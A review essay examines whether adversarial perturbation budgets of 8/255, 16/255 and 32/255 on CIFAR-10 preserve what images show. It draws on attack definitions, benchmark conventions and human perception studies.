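# Do adversarial perturbations of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 preserve what CIFAR-10 images show?

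## The assumption behind the perturbation budget

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. The set is also a standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, which is how well classifiers perform on images deliberately altered to make them fail.

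The altered images are called adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to them in 2013. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Szegedy's group took images that a leading classifier labelled correctly and changed each so slightly that a person typically could not tell the new image from the old, but the classifier gave the new image a different label.

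Studying this systematically requires a rule about which changes count, and the most common rule limits their size. No colour value in the image may change by more than a fixed amount, called the budget and written ε. All the images within the budget of a given photograph make up its ε-ball. (Measuring distance by the largest change to any single value is called using the L∞ norm.) Researchers treat everything in the ball as a picture of the same thing. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step scale of a colour value. Some work uses 16/255 or 32/255. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point to two defences from 2019 and 2020 that aim to resist changes of up to 32/255.

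### How large the ball is

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. If each value changes by the full budget ε, the new image is at a corner of the ball. Its Euclidean distance from the original is then ε × √3,072, where colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Share of the colour range | Largest change in the difference between two values | Euclidean distance to the farthest corner |
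|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 16 steps | 1.74 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 32 steps | 3.48 |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 64 steps | 6.96 |

The third column matters more for what people see than the second. One region can get lighter while its neighbour gets darker, so contrast can shift by twice the budget. At 32/255, that is about a quarter of the range. At 8/255, an attacker can make an object disappear if it differs from its background by 16 steps or fewer, by pushing the two towards each other.

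The ball also contains a very large number of images. Away from the ends of the range, a colour value can take 17 whole-number settings within 8 steps of where it started, which gives 17 to the power 3,072 possible images, or roughly 10 to the power 3,780. Most of them look like the original with faint noise on top. What a perturbation shows a viewer also depends on its direction. A random perturbation of 16/255 means nothing to a viewer, but Tramèr and colleagues cite a result on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, in which a perturbation of that size made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. "Shower curtain" is itself an ImageNet class.

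The assumption that a perturbation preserves what an image shows must fail at some size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into uniform grey. No classifier or person can recover the label from that. The dispute is over the size, between zero and half the range, at which perturbations start to change what an image shows.

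### How attacks, training and scores use the ball

The standard way of searching the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the model's loss, a number that rises as the model puts less confidence in the original label. The attack starts at a random point in the ball. It computes, for each of the 3,072 values, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each value one small step in the direction that raises it. If a value has now strayed outside the budget, the attack puts it back at the edge. Then it repeats. In symbols:

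x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y is the original label, θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss, ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the colour values, α is the step size, and Π is the operation that returns the image to the ball if a step takes it outside. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, four upward steps take a colour value from 120 to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so Π sets it back to 128.

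Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation δ for a given image, which PGD approximates. E is the average over images and their labels, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the researcher runs PGD on each batch of images against the current model, then updates the model on the perturbed images with their original labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Their model scored 87.3% on unperturbed test images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. A network of the same design without adversarial training scored 95.2% on unperturbed images, so the training that made the model more robust also lowered its accuracy on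 those images by 7.9 percentage points.

The formula keeps the label y fixed whether or not x + δ still shows an object of class y. If the perturbed image no longer shows one, training pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

Robust accuracy rests on the same convention, since it is the share of test images on which a model gives the original label everywhere in the ball. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Certified methods prove a lower bound. Weak attacks had made many defences look more robust than they were, and Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack to address this in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks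 and has no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that moves an image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, with up to 5,000 queries to the model. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on this test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set the budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a separate ranking for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Perturbations within the 8/255 budget can be about three and a half times that long, although the Euclidean limit lets an attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. They exclude some kinds of model, such as those with random components, because these can make the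 standard attacks fail without being much more robust. The top entry in an early edition of the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, later reached 74%.

All of these numbers measure how often a model's prediction under attack matches the original label. AutoAttack involves no human judgement, so a model that classifies a perturbed ship as an airplane is marked wrong even if every person who saw the image would also call it an airplane.

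### The assumption, stated exactly

Tramèr and colleagues represent human judgement with a labelling oracle, O. For any image, O returns the class that people would give it, or the symbol ⊥ if people cannot assign it to any class. The oracle is an idealisation, so a study has to replace it with actual people and a voting rule. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new label.

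With the oracle in hand, they define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation for an image x with label y:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

In words: how far one has to go from this photograph before people see a different class. The assumption behind a budget is then that

ε < ε*(x) for every image x.

The budget is one number for the whole dataset, while ε*(x) differs from photograph to photograph, so the smallest ε*(x) determines whether the assumption holds for every image. Because ε*(x) is already a minimum over all directions, the assumption covers every perturbation within the budget. If somebody can turn one ship into an airplane by changing pixel values by at most 8 steps, the assumption is false for 8/255, even if it holds for all the other images. The budget could still be useful, depending on how many images fail and whether attacks find the perturbations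 that change what those images show. Bartoldson and colleagues found some of these perturbations among the images that defeated their best model at 8/255.

Because the definition of ε*(x) ignores ⊥, a budget can satisfy the inequality and still let an attacker erase what the image shows. For example, an image might show a grey bird against a sky only 16 steps lighter. A perturbation of 8/255 can make the bird vanish, and people looking at the blank result would name no class. "Bird" is then no longer a fair answer, but the perturbation does not count towards ε*(x) because the label has not changed to another class. When Tramèr and colleagues state the assumption in words, they use a stronger condition, that O(x + Δ) = O(x) for every perturbation within the budget, which rules out the vanished bird.

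A perturbation budget can be too small as well as too large, because the size of a change in colour values is a poor guide to whether it alters what an image shows. Brightening a whole photograph of a ship by 40 steps exceeds even the 32/255 budget, but the photograph still plainly shows a ship unless it was nearly white to begin with. A model robust only to very small changes may misclassify the brightened version. If the budget exceeds ε*(x), however, a model that keeps its answer throughout the ball must be wrong somewhere inside it. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "invariance adversarial example" for an image on which people have changed their answer but the model has not.

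A better measure of distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an ideal one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer to a given image than images of any other class, one could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Any simple budget will therefore be a compromise, and the practical question is how bad a compromise 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 are.

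### Three meanings of "preserving"

Researchers use different criteria to justify a perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues want the allowed set to capture "perceptual similarity". Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds "chosen such that the true label should stay the same". In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) say the usual assumption is that every point in the ball is semantically identical to the original. Once a perturbation is large enough to see, an image can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

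The strictest reading is that nobody notices the change. Gilmer and colleagues call this an indistinguishable perturbation. They separate it from a content-preserving perturbation, where the attacker may alter the image visibly as long as it still shows the same thing. For example, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match might crop the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers see the cropping but don't care, because they can still watch the fight. *SoK* (2024), a survey that sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, places most of the older research in one of these two categories. The literature has not always kept them apart. Gilmer and colleagues observe that many papers treat norms as stand-ins for perception, although by the time they wrote, the perturbations in recent work were usually large enough to see.

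Requiring a perturbation to preserve the label is weaker than requiring it to be imperceptible. A perturbation can also preserve the label while making the image ambiguous. For example, people who must pick one of ten classes may all still pick "horse" for an image in which the horse's legs have dissolved and its head has begun to look like a frog's. Lee and colleagues argue that even where the label does not change, a perturbation can mix in features of another class or erase those of the original.

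A benchmark does not need the first kind of preservation, because it counts only the original label as correct, and visible speckle over a truck does not make "truck" wrong. This weakens one objection to the standard test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detection algorithms identify AutoAttack's images almost perfectly. That is a serious point about attackers who must avoid detection, but it does not settle whether the original labels are still correct.

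A benchmark needs the second kind, because without it models lose points for agreeing with people. Ambiguity is harder to classify. Lee and colleagues think it is tolerable in a test, where one can go by the dominant content of the image, but harmful in training, where the model learns the wrong features from it. That seems right for mild cases. But when people split evenly between "horse" and "frog", the image has no dominant content, and a careful person might make the same mistake as a model that answers "frog". A fair benchmark therefore needs the original label to remain the clear best answer. This requirement rules out label changes and severe ambiguity, but allows any amount of visible noise.

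### How 8/255 became the convention

The number 8 did not come from this reasoning. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues adopted the L∞ ball because recent work had treated it as a natural notion of similarity, and they called richer notions an important direction for future research. They set the budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without giving a reason. For MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, they set it at 0.3 of the range, almost ten times as large.

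The budget then spread because researchers needed comparable results. Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their models in a public challenge, and Croce and colleagues report that testing new attacks on those models, and on one other group's, had become common practice. Anyone who tested a new defence at another budget would have had no earlier results to compare it with. RobustBench, launched in 2020, took its thresholds from the literature, on the understanding that they had been chosen to keep labels unchanged. The CIFAR-10 threshold, however, goes back to an experiment reported without any argument that labels would stay the same. It may still be a good choice, but its wide use is not evidence that anyone checked whether it preserves labels.

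*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, still uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and explains the choice as "similar to all previous works". The paper reduces the budget to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of human kidney cells in eight classes, partly to keep the changes imperceptible and partly to avoid accidentally altering an image's true label. It makes no such reduction for PathMNIST, a set of equally small colour images of colorectal tissue, although it says the classes in both medical datasets lie closer together than those of CIFAR-10.

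## What researchers saw when they inspected images at the three budgets

The most direct way to check the assumption is to perturb some CIFAR-10 images and look at them. Lee and colleagues did this in 2020 at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They attacked an adversarially trained model using the Carlini-Wagner loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. A classifier computes a raw score for each class before it turns the scores into probabilities, and this loss compares the score of the original class y with the highest score among the other classes:

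L_CW(x) = max over i ≠ y of z_i(x) − z_y(x)

Here z_i(x) is the raw score of class i for the image x. Suppose a picture of a ship scores 6 for ship, 4 for airplane and 1 for truck. The loss is 4 − 6 = −2, and it becomes positive once the airplane score exceeds the ship score and the model misclassifies the image. The attack uses PGD to raise this loss inside the ε-ball. As long as airplane is the highest-scoring wrong class, each step lowers the ship score relative to the airplane score, and the truck score plays no part. The perturbation therefore tends to move the image towards one class, which makes it easier to see what has gone wrong.

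### Five images at three budgets

Lee and colleagues show five images: a ship that the attack moves towards airplane, two horses and a bird that it moves towards frog, and an automobile that it moves towards ship. At 32/255 they judged that the labels had changed completely. The ship, for example, had become an airplane. At 16/255 they found the labels often ambiguous. The ship could pass for either a ship or an airplane, and one of the horses had lost its shape. At 8/255 they found that all the images kept their labels, though some, such as the bird, looked like a mixture of two classes.

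If people in general would agree about the ship, the assumption is false at 32/255. The pictures are much weaker evidence of how common such changes are. Lee and colleagues do not say how they chose the five images, and since they argue that these changes harm training, they had a reason to show clear cases. Even five randomly chosen images would have told them little about 8/255. If 45% of all CIFAR-10 images changed class at that budget, a random sample of five would still contain no changed images about one time in twenty.

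The authors were also the only judges, and they knew each original image and the class it was being moved towards, both of which their figure shows alongside the perturbed versions. Having just seen the original ship makes it easier to see a ship at 16/255, but having read "ship to airplane" makes it easier to see an airplane, and it is hard to guess which bias is stronger. Finding the oracle label would require people who see only the perturbed image.

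How much of an image's content survives also depends on the attack. When Lee and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with one that spreads the change over all the other classes, images at 32/255 kept more of their original content. But the budget still allows the more damaging perturbations, so this result doesn't show that a 32/255 limit preserves content.

### Where other authors agree and disagree

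Two other groups inspected perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, wanted to train models for budgets above 8/255 and had to decide which perturbations a model should resist. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a robustness score that averages a model's accuracy over a range of budgets. They had to decide where the range should end, and chose two upper limits, 16/255 and 30/255.

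| | Lee and colleagues | Addepalli and colleagues | Bouniot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Labels kept, some content mixed | Change imperceptible | No separate judgement |
| 16/255 | Labels often ambiguous | Some images partly changed, others apparently unchanged | Change barely detectable |
| 30/255 or 32/255 | Labels changed completely | Labels changed in many cases | Class severely altered and hard to recognise |
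| Model attacked | Robust | Robust and standard | Not stated |

The three groups broadly agree about the largest budget. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that robustness at 32/255 has no practical relevance because so many images no longer show the original class. Bouniot and colleagues think people can still recognise images somewhat above 16/255 but not above 30/255.

The papers disagree about 16/255, and not only in wording, because an image cannot be ambiguous between a ship and an airplane if the change to it is barely detectable. They disagree less sharply about 8/255, where Lee and colleagues saw mixed content and Addepalli and colleagues saw no change. Addepalli and colleagues' training procedure even treats perturbations of up to 12/255 as imperceptible when the largest budget is 16/255. That is hard to reconcile with the deformed horse at 16/255, unless images change very abruptly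 between 12/255 and 16/255.

The three groups may disagree partly because they looked at different small sets of images, and each could be right about the images it saw. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that an image's contrast largely determines how small a perturbation can change its class. In their examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, low-contrast images changed class at the two largest budgets shown, while high-contrast images kept theirs. This makes sense because ε limits how much each pixel can change, so faint objects are the easiest to erase.

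The contrast examples probably understate what the smaller budgets allow, because Addepalli and colleagues computed each perturbation at the largest budget and then reduced it to fit the smaller ones. An attack run separately at a smaller budget might find a more effective change. Addepalli and colleagues also set the limit for imperceptible perturbations on SVHN at 4/255, half their limit for CIFAR-10, so a budget that keeps perturbations imperceptible on one dataset may not do so on another.

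### Why the attacked model matters

Differences between the attacked models may also explain the disagreement. PGD uses the model's gradient to choose how to change an image. According to Lee and colleagues, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2018 that the gradients of standard models look like noise to people, while those of adversarially trained models line up with features people can see.

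Two perturbations of the same L∞ size can look very different, depending on the model used to make them. With a standard model, neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions, which produces speckle, whereas with a robust model, many of the pixels along an edge or across a patch change in the same direction. The eye averages out speckle over a few pixels, but a patch that has darkened as a whole looks like a shape.

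Why should adversarial training change the gradients in this way? Addepalli and colleagues analyse a toy problem, taken from Tsipras and colleagues, in which the label y is either +1 or −1. The data contain one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} are drawn from normal distributions with mean αy and standard deviation 1

The strong feature x₁ represents what people use to recognize an image, such as the outline of a ship. Each weak feature carries almost no information alone, but a model can average them. With d = 10,000, α = 0.03 and p = 0.9, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature matches it only 90% of the time. A standard model, trained for accuracy alone, will therefore rely mostly on the average.

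An attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. That is a small fraction of each feature's normal variation, but it moves the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a model that predicts the label from the average's sign is wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature hasn't changed, so a person would give the same label as before.

Shifts of that size make the average misleading, so a model trained against them has to rely on x₁. To fool this robust model, an attacker has to alter x₁, the feature that people use. A successful attack on a robust model therefore tends to change what people see, though it also needs a bigger perturbation. The toy problem explains only a tendency, because real photographs do not divide so neatly into strong and weak features, and real robust models still make mistakes that people would not.

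Addepalli and colleagues also found that, at large budgets, gradient-based attacks on robust models tended to make CIFAR-10 images look like another class. For example, they show a frog that looks partly like a deer at 16/255. For strong attacks that preserve the true class, they use gradient-free methods, including AutoAttack's Square Attack.

Anyone who tests a budget by attacking a standard model is therefore likely to see harmless speckle and conclude that the budget is safe. Robustness benchmarks mostly attack robust models, because those are the models they are built to score, and the same budget can do more damage to images when the model is robust. This could also explain why Bouniot and colleagues judged perturbations of 16/255 to be mild. They used PGD but do not name the model they attacked to make their pictures. If it was a standard model, "barely detectable" and "often ambiguous"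 could both accurately describe perturbations of 16/255.

### Experiments with people on larger photographs

Several groups have measured how such perturbations affect people other than the authors, though with photographs much larger than those in CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built perturbations with a budget of 32/255 against ten standard ImageNet models at once. They added to each model a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail people would miss.

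Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of high-contrast noise, and then had them choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unperturbed pictures, which makes small effects easier to measure. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its image. This kept the amount and texture of the noise the same, but the noise no longer lined up with the picture.

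People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the controls. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same task, budget and participant counts, in which adversarial perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval). The attacks of Elsayed and colleagues succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to build them.

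A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making the image harder to recognize. To test for this, Elsayed and colleagues gave people choices in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb an image of an airplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People picked the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, so the perturbations carried some information about the class. This condition used a slightly larger budget of 40/255.

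Elsayed and colleagues say that although people made mistakes on the perturbed images when hurried, they would generally still give the original class if they had unlimited time. They invite readers to confirm this from the pictures, which again relies on judgement by eye. They show one exception, a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. A perturbation of only 8 steps made it look more like a dog, even on long viewing, and they left it out of the experiment.

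Veerabadran and colleagues tested untimed viewing of cat and dog images at 32/255. People's error rate was 13.5% on adversarial images and 8.9% on the controls. This difference of 4.6 percentage points is much smaller than the wholesale label changes that Lee and colleagues saw at the same budget. The source of the perturbations could explain much of the gap, though the larger photographs may also have helped people recognize the original class.

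Veerabadran and colleagues then tried budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps with a more sensitive task. They showed people two perturbed versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, so neither version actually showed a cat. In each of the three main experiments, which had almost 400 participants each, people chose the picture that the networks rated as more like the named class more often than chance. The average excess was between 3 and 7 percentage points, depending on the experiment, and it grew with the budget. At 2 steps, in the version of the task with two competing target classes, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a separate network chose it 85.3% of the time.

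People made relatively few errors even at 16 steps when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images. The perturbations swayed people's choices between near-identical pictures without replacing the main content of either, so those choices should not be read as label changes at 2/255.

Forced choices also call for some caution, because a short list of answers can easily produce apparent agreement between people and networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that much of the agreement looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images, the answers on offer and other details of the design, agreement fell almost to chance. Their criticism applies less to the paired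 comparisons of Veerabadran and colleagues, where people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class they were asked about.

### Perturbations from robust models

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) directly compared standard and robust models as sources of perturbations, which none of the experiments above did. They used one standard network and three of the same design that had undergone adversarial training at different strengths. With each network, they perturbed photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the largest single change. A group of 119 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine classes, such as dog, bird, fish and insect.

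Most of the results concern perturbations of length 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of such a photograph, a perturbation of this length changes each value by about 20/255, so its overall size is between 16/255 and 32/255. Random perturbations up to this length did not impair people's recognition of objects.

Perturbations from the standard model hardly affected people either. When the perturbations came from the network trained at the middle strength, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. But people had to choose one of nine options, so someone guessing at a blank picture would also miss the original class 89% of the time. The perturbations could therefore have merely erased the objects.

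In a second experiment, Gaziv and colleagues perturbed each picture towards a class fixed in advance. People chose that class 60% of the time, against about 11% for guessing, so the perturbations did more than erase the original class. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no such effect. The targeted class passed 10% of answers at a length of 9 (about 6 steps per value if spread evenly) when the perturbations came from the robust model, but never reached 10% at any length up to 30 when they came from the standard model. The disruption was largely the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

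This is the best evidence that whether people see something else depends on the source model as well as the size of the perturbation. Disrupting people's perception typically took a perturbation about twice as large as the one that equally disrupted a second robust network of the same kind, so some images that fool a robust model will still show people the original class.

The figures cannot be applied to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because photographs of this size have 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, and a Euclidean limit lets an attacker concentrate the change where it matters most. Gaziv and colleagues also tried an L∞ limit and judged by eye that its effects were comparable. However, they found that networks trained against L∞ perturbations, as models built for the 8/255 benchmark usually are, were significantly weaker at steering people towards a chosen class.

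## Crowd studies of what people notice and what they mislabel

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether two images that are close in pixel values must also look alike. (Lp-norms are a family of distances that includes the L∞ norm and Euclidean distance.) They doubted that people would give useful answers if asked directly about similarity, because pictures can be similar in so many ways. So they showed original CIFAR-10 images to one group and the perturbed versions to another, and asked both groups what each picture was. If the answers differ, the original and perturbed images can't look the same, but if they match, the images are probably similar.

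### Three groups at one budget

For the L∞ experiment, Sharif and colleagues picked 100 random test images and set the budget at 0.1 of the colour range, or 25.5/255, a value from earlier work on attacks. They recruited 99 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and split them into three groups. The first group saw the unperturbed images. The second saw versions meant to fool the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues while staying as similar as possible to the originals. The third saw versions meant to fool both the network and people, which the researchers steered to look different from the originals.

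Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing among the ten classes, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The images appeared at their original size and enlarged two and four times. Another 99 people did the same task in a second experiment, which fixed the Euclidean distance from the original at 6 instead of limiting the largest change.

| | Unperturbed | Steered to stay similar | Steered to look different |
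|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget 0.1: accuracy | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L∞ budget 0.1: mean confidence | 4.45 | 3.98 | 3.04 |
| L∞ budget 0.1: participants | 36 | 31 | 32 |
| Euclidean distance 6: accuracy | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Euclidean distance 6: mean confidence | 4.31 | 4.37 | 2.97 |
| Euclidean distance 6: participants | 25 | 38 | 36 |

In the L∞ experiment, people disagreed with the official CIFAR-10 label 9% of the time on unperturbed images, so only errors above that rate can be attributed to the perturbation. Perturbations that kept the images similar to the originals lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and those designed to make them look different lowered it by another 43.

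The second drop is more important because both perturbed groups saw versions of the same photographs, made with the same budget, kind of attack and model. The main difference was the direction of the perturbation, so at this budget, whether people kept the label depended largely on the direction. Elsayed and colleagues used upside-down perturbations as a similar control.

An L∞ budget limits only the largest change, so the images that stayed similar may have had most of their values changed by much less than 25 steps. The Euclidean experiment avoids this problem because every perturbation had the same length, and accuracy still differed by 32 points between the two perturbed groups.

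Sharif and colleagues also found that people can tolerate large perturbations designed to keep the image similar to the original. With such perturbations of length 6, people's accuracy was 89%, not significantly below the 93% for unperturbed images. A length of 6 is more than any perturbation within the 0.1 budget can reach (0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54). Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by about 28 steps.

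### How structural similarity steered the images

To steer the images, Sharif and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM), a score from research on image quality that compares two images region by region. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, give its formula as a product of three factors:

SSIM(x, x′) = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] × [(2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)] × [(c + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)]

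Here μ and μ′ are the mean values of the two regions, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and c is their covariance. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable when a region is nearly uniform. The first factor compares brightness, the second compares contrast, and the third compares the pattern of light and dark. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

Suppose half of a region has the value 118 and the other half 138, and an attacker may change each by 25 steps. Pushing the halves apart gives 93 and 163. This keeps the mean at 128 and the pattern the same but increases the contrast, and the score without the constants is 0.53. Shifting each half the other way gives 143 and 113. The contrast is similar to the original, but the light half is now the dark half, and the score is −0.92. The two perturbations have the same L∞ size and the same Euclidean length.

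In the L∞ experiment, Sharif and colleagues alternated between a PGD step to fool the model and an adjustment to raise the image's SSIM with the original. For the group that saw different-looking images, they lowered the SSIM instead. In the Euclidean experiment, they started the attack from an image at distance 6 with either a high or a low SSIM, and rescaled the perturbation to length 6 after every step.

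SSIM was used only to make the images, which people then judged. This matters because SSIM is a poor guide to what an image shows. Sharif and colleagues found two pictures of different animals that scored 0.89 against each other, while one of them scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. Slightly rotating a picture of a horse lowered its score to 0.36.

*RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has mean scores of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The falling scores show that the images change more as the budget grows, but they cannot show when an image changes class, because the two different animals scored higher against each other than the average image did against its own original at 8/255.

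### What the labels show about each budget

Every image within 25.5/255 of the original is also within 32/255, so some perturbations within the largest budget reduce people's average accuracy on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images to 36% or lower. This is much stronger evidence than the five images that Lee and colleagues inspected, because the images were chosen at random and judged by people other than the researchers.

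The result can't be extended to smaller budgets. A budget of 25.5/255 is about 1.6 times 16/255 and 3.2 times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but add that lower thresholds may also stop attacks from fooling models. They tested only two networks and two datasets. Learning what happens at 8/255 requires labels for CIFAR-10 images perturbed at 8/255, which Bartoldson and colleagues later collected.

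The 36% figure also does not estimate how well people would do on the images in a robustness benchmark. PGD and AutoAttack are not designed to make an image look different to people, or to keep it similar by raising its SSIM. Sharif and colleagues warn against taking their results as proof that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were perceptible. Their claim is about what the budget permits, as is the assumption that perturbations within it preserve the label.

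Because people had to choose one of ten classes, low accuracy alone cannot distinguish a label change from an ambiguous image. The confidence ratings help here, especially next to a third experiment that Sharif and colleagues ran on handwritten digits with 201 people. (The three experiments add up to 399 participants, although the abstract that Sharif and colleagues published in the workshop proceedings gives 299.)

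In that experiment, an algorithm changed an average of 4.9% of the pixels to fool a network, and people still read the digits correctly 97% of the time. A member of the team then edited the same 75 digits by hand, using the network's output as a guide, to fool both the network and people. These edits changed slightly fewer pixels, 4.5% on average (about 35 of 784). People's accuracy fell to 3%, and the majority vote matched the original label for none of the edited digits.

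People were nearly as confident about the edited digits (4.19) as about the originals (4.47). They clearly saw a different digit, so these edits count as label changes. For the CIFAR-10 images steered to look different, confidence was only 3.04, and more than a third of the answers still matched the original. Many of those images were probably ambiguous, though some may have changed class outright.

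Thirty-two people answered 25 questions each about the 100 images in that group, so each image received about eight answers. Eight answers are enough for a decent average, but too few to settle the oracle label of an image on which people disagree.

### How often people notice

Sharif and colleagues used people's labels as a stand-in for similarity, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Someone checking for people in disguise, for example, needs to know whether anything looks wrong, rather than what the picture shows. Sen and colleagues add that people notice small changes in an ordinary-sized image well before they would put it in another category.

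In their own experiment, Sen and colleagues had people use the arrow keys to increase a perturbation until the image looked just noticeably different from the original. They kept the results of 42 attentive participants, who viewed three photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed a change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 steps and a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels at 12 steps. No single L∞ budget can therefore mark the limit of what people notice, which also depends on which pixels change and how.

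Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether people notice perturbations at fixed budgets. They wanted to replace the L∞ ball with one based on a learned measure of visual distance, and needed human judgements to check that measure. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, they showed people two photographs, an original and a perturbed version, for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. People then said whether the two were the same or different.

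The photographs came from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the attacks targeted models trained to resist them. People called the pairs different 7% of the time at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called identical pairs different 4.1% of the time, so the 2/255 perturbations were barely noticeable.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, obtained much higher rates with a different task. Their human trial accompanies a proposed form of adversarial training that leaves the most important regions of an image unperturbed. They showed 330 people 50 images each and asked whether each image was perturbed. The images were photographs of 200 bird species, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Each person saw ten photographs, each shown untouched and perturbed at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

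People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They identified perturbed images more than half the time from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Their misses at the smallest sizes show that they weren't answering "perturbed" every time, which would have scored well because four fifths of the images were perturbed.

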